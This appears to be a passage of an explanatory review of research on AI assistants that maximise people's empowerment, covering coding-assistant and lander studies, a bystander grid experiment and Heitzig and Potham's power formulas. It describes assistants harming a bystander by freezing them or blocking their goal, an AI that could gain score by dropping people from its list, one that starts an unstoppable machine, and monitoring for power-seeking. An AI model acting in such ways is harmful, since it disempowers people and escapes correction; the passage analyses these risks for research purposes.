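If the next piece is predictable, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant may as well do it. But a piece can be hard to predict and still give the programmer little influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The method never measures what happens later, so one could describe it as advice to stop when unsure, without mentioning empowerment.

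One small model trained to empower people more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative, when another language model played the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the trained assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

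The new assistant also interrupted people less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. So people saw about a third as much suggested text and, by these figures, accepted about 17 suggestions each instead of 21. They may have liked the new assistant simply because it interrupted them less. Comparing it with an assistant that suggested equally little text but stopped at arbitrary points would show whether stopping before decisions matters to people, as it seemed to in the simulations.

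The cutoff also needed adjusting. It was about 80% in the simulations, but the researchers chose about 6% for the human study after a pilot study. As with the lander, they had to find out from users how much the assistant should leave to them.

### Who told the assistants whom to help

Designers specified for each system which entities were agents, and for most systems they also supplied a description of the person's actions.

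| Study | Whom the designers chose | What counted as that person's actions | Who played the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, grid | The person among the blocks | Moving to any free neighbouring square | A program |
| Du and colleagues, lander | Whoever was flying the craft | Six combinations of thrusters | Programs, then 20 people |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | The leader | Often not needed, since the helper tracked the leader's states | Trained programs |
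| Myers and colleagues | The person or cook | The moves in the game, which the assistant could see | Programs |
| Ellis and colleagues | The programmer | Typing, and accepting or rejecting suggestions | A language model, then 18 people |

These studies therefore test only part of the universal claim, that giving someone more options tends to help once the designers have specified whom to help and what that person can do. No grid contained a mechanical figure that the assistant could have mistaken for the person. In the two studies with real people, the assistant didn't have to identify whom to help, because it was always whoever held the controls.

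Even so, the lander study ran into the problem of deciding where an agent ends. The pilot and co-pilot steered the same craft, so the bonus measured how freely the craft could move, whoever was steering. Participants' comments suggested that they gained stability but lost some control of the side thrusters. They rated their control higher with the bonus than without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

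### Helping one person at another's cost

Most of these experiments had one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. On a five-by-five grid, a simulated user and bystander each tried to reach their own goals, while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers told the assistant which one was the user. They then measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps and compared it with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

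They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each. The figures are the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

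The problem isn't specific to empowerment, since goal inference produced the worst result. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way. The empowerment assistant had little reason to do this because it assumed the bystander would move at random. An assistant with a better model of the bystander might have more reason to freeze them.

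Some of the harm was obvious. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Other cases count as harm only in comparison with an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it, so leaving it counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant at all. The percentages therefore include help the assistant failed to give as well as damage it did.

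Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached their goals significantly less often. Yang and colleagues note that the mathematics does not determine how much weight each person should get, and that an assistant would need to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a busy place.

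### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham's measure, from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, is meant for whole populations. For each person, it starts with a list of goals they might have, where a goal is a set of states such as "at home this evening". The AI makes no guess about which of these the person actually has. The person's power is

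W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals, V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they had it, and ζ is a number above 1 that makes unreliable options count for less. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone with four goals and only an even chance of reaching whichever they choose has 0 bits, since 4 × 0.25 = 1.

Heitzig and Potham build human limits into V. Their AI assumes that people act partly from habit, don't always find the best action, and prepare for the worst the AI might do within its commitments. This gives the AI a reason to make itself predictable. Suppose it controls a machine with four drinks and hasn't promised that the buttons will match their labels. A cautious person has no reason to prefer any button, so they press one at random and get the drink they want a quarter of the time, which gives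 W = −2 bits. Without knowing which drink the person wants, the AI can raise W to 2 bits by committing to the labels, provided the person can then get any drink reliably.

This improves on channel capacity, which can give a person the maximum score for buttons they don't understand. But the result still depends on the list of goals. If each pattern of twenty lamps is a separate goal, the lamps again count for 20 bits. Heitzig and Potham hope to take the list from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. The AI would then need no data about an individual's wishes, but would rely on a general picture of human values.

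They also don't want the AI to always take the action with the highest score, in case the score is wrong. In their scheme, the AI might be four times as likely to choose an action that scores −1 as one that scores −2. This limits the damage from a flawed measure, but it also makes the AI a less reliable helper, because it sometimes picks the second-best action on purpose.

### Adding up many people's power

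Adding up everyone's bits treats one more bit for a billionaire the same as one more bit for a prisoner. Heitzig and Potham instead use

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η,

where the sum runs over all people, ξ is at least 1 and η is above 1. Take two people with 3 bits and 1 bit, and let ξ = 1. The sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, and the AI tries to make it small. Another bit for the stronger person reduces it to 0.56, while another bit for the weaker one reduces it to 0.375. If the weaker person lost their only bit, the sum would be at least 1, however much power the stronger one gained. The formula therefore protects a person's last bit from being traded away for someone else's benefit.

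The exponent η does something similar over time. With η = 2, two years with a sum of 0.5 each are better than one year at 0.25 and one at 0.75, although the average is the same. This discourages the AI from sacrificing people's power now to give them more later. The exponent doesn't make the AI value what people get by using up that power.

Heitzig and Potham take these features from welfare economics, and a designer with other views about inequality could choose other numbers. They also take the list of people as given. If the AI could revise the list, their formula would reward it for leaving people out, as a simple average does. Removing the weaker person in the example would reduce the sum from 0.625 to 0.125, a bigger improvement than the AI could achieve by helping that person, and adding a newborn child would make the score worse.

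### Limiting the AI's own empowerment instead

The opposite proposal is to have the AI minimise its own empowerment. Such an AI wouldn't need to find any agent but itself, so no animatronic robot could mislead it. It would also know its own actions much better than anyone else's. Yang and colleagues describe a related idea, attainable utility preservation, as concerned with the agent's own ability to satisfy various objectives.

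Developers could also use such a measure to monitor AI systems. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, suggest it as a first check for power-seeking, but note that an agent with high empowerment needn't be seeking power. Ellis and colleagues report that empowerment in this work correlated closely with how well the agents did their tasks. Penalising an AI's empowerment would therefore probably also make it less competent. A penalty severe enough to stop an assistant from moving blocks would also stop it from freeing someone trapped behind them. Du and colleagues mention earlier work on companions in computer games, in which it was useful to include the companion's own empowerment alongside the player's.

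Low empowerment doesn't make an AI harmless. If an AI has started a machine that nobody, including the AI, can stop, then every action it can still take leads to the same result, and it has 0 bits of empowerment over what happens. An AI that only minimised its empowerment would have a reason to create such situations.

The bystander experiment suggests that an assistant's effect on bystanders depends on which powers it has, not just how many. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 56% of layouts when it could move only neighbouring boxes, but in 31% when it could move any box. Yang and colleagues think it got in the bystander's way less often because it had more ways to help the user. For an assistant that used goal inference instead, adding the power to freeze people raised the figure from 58% to 96%.
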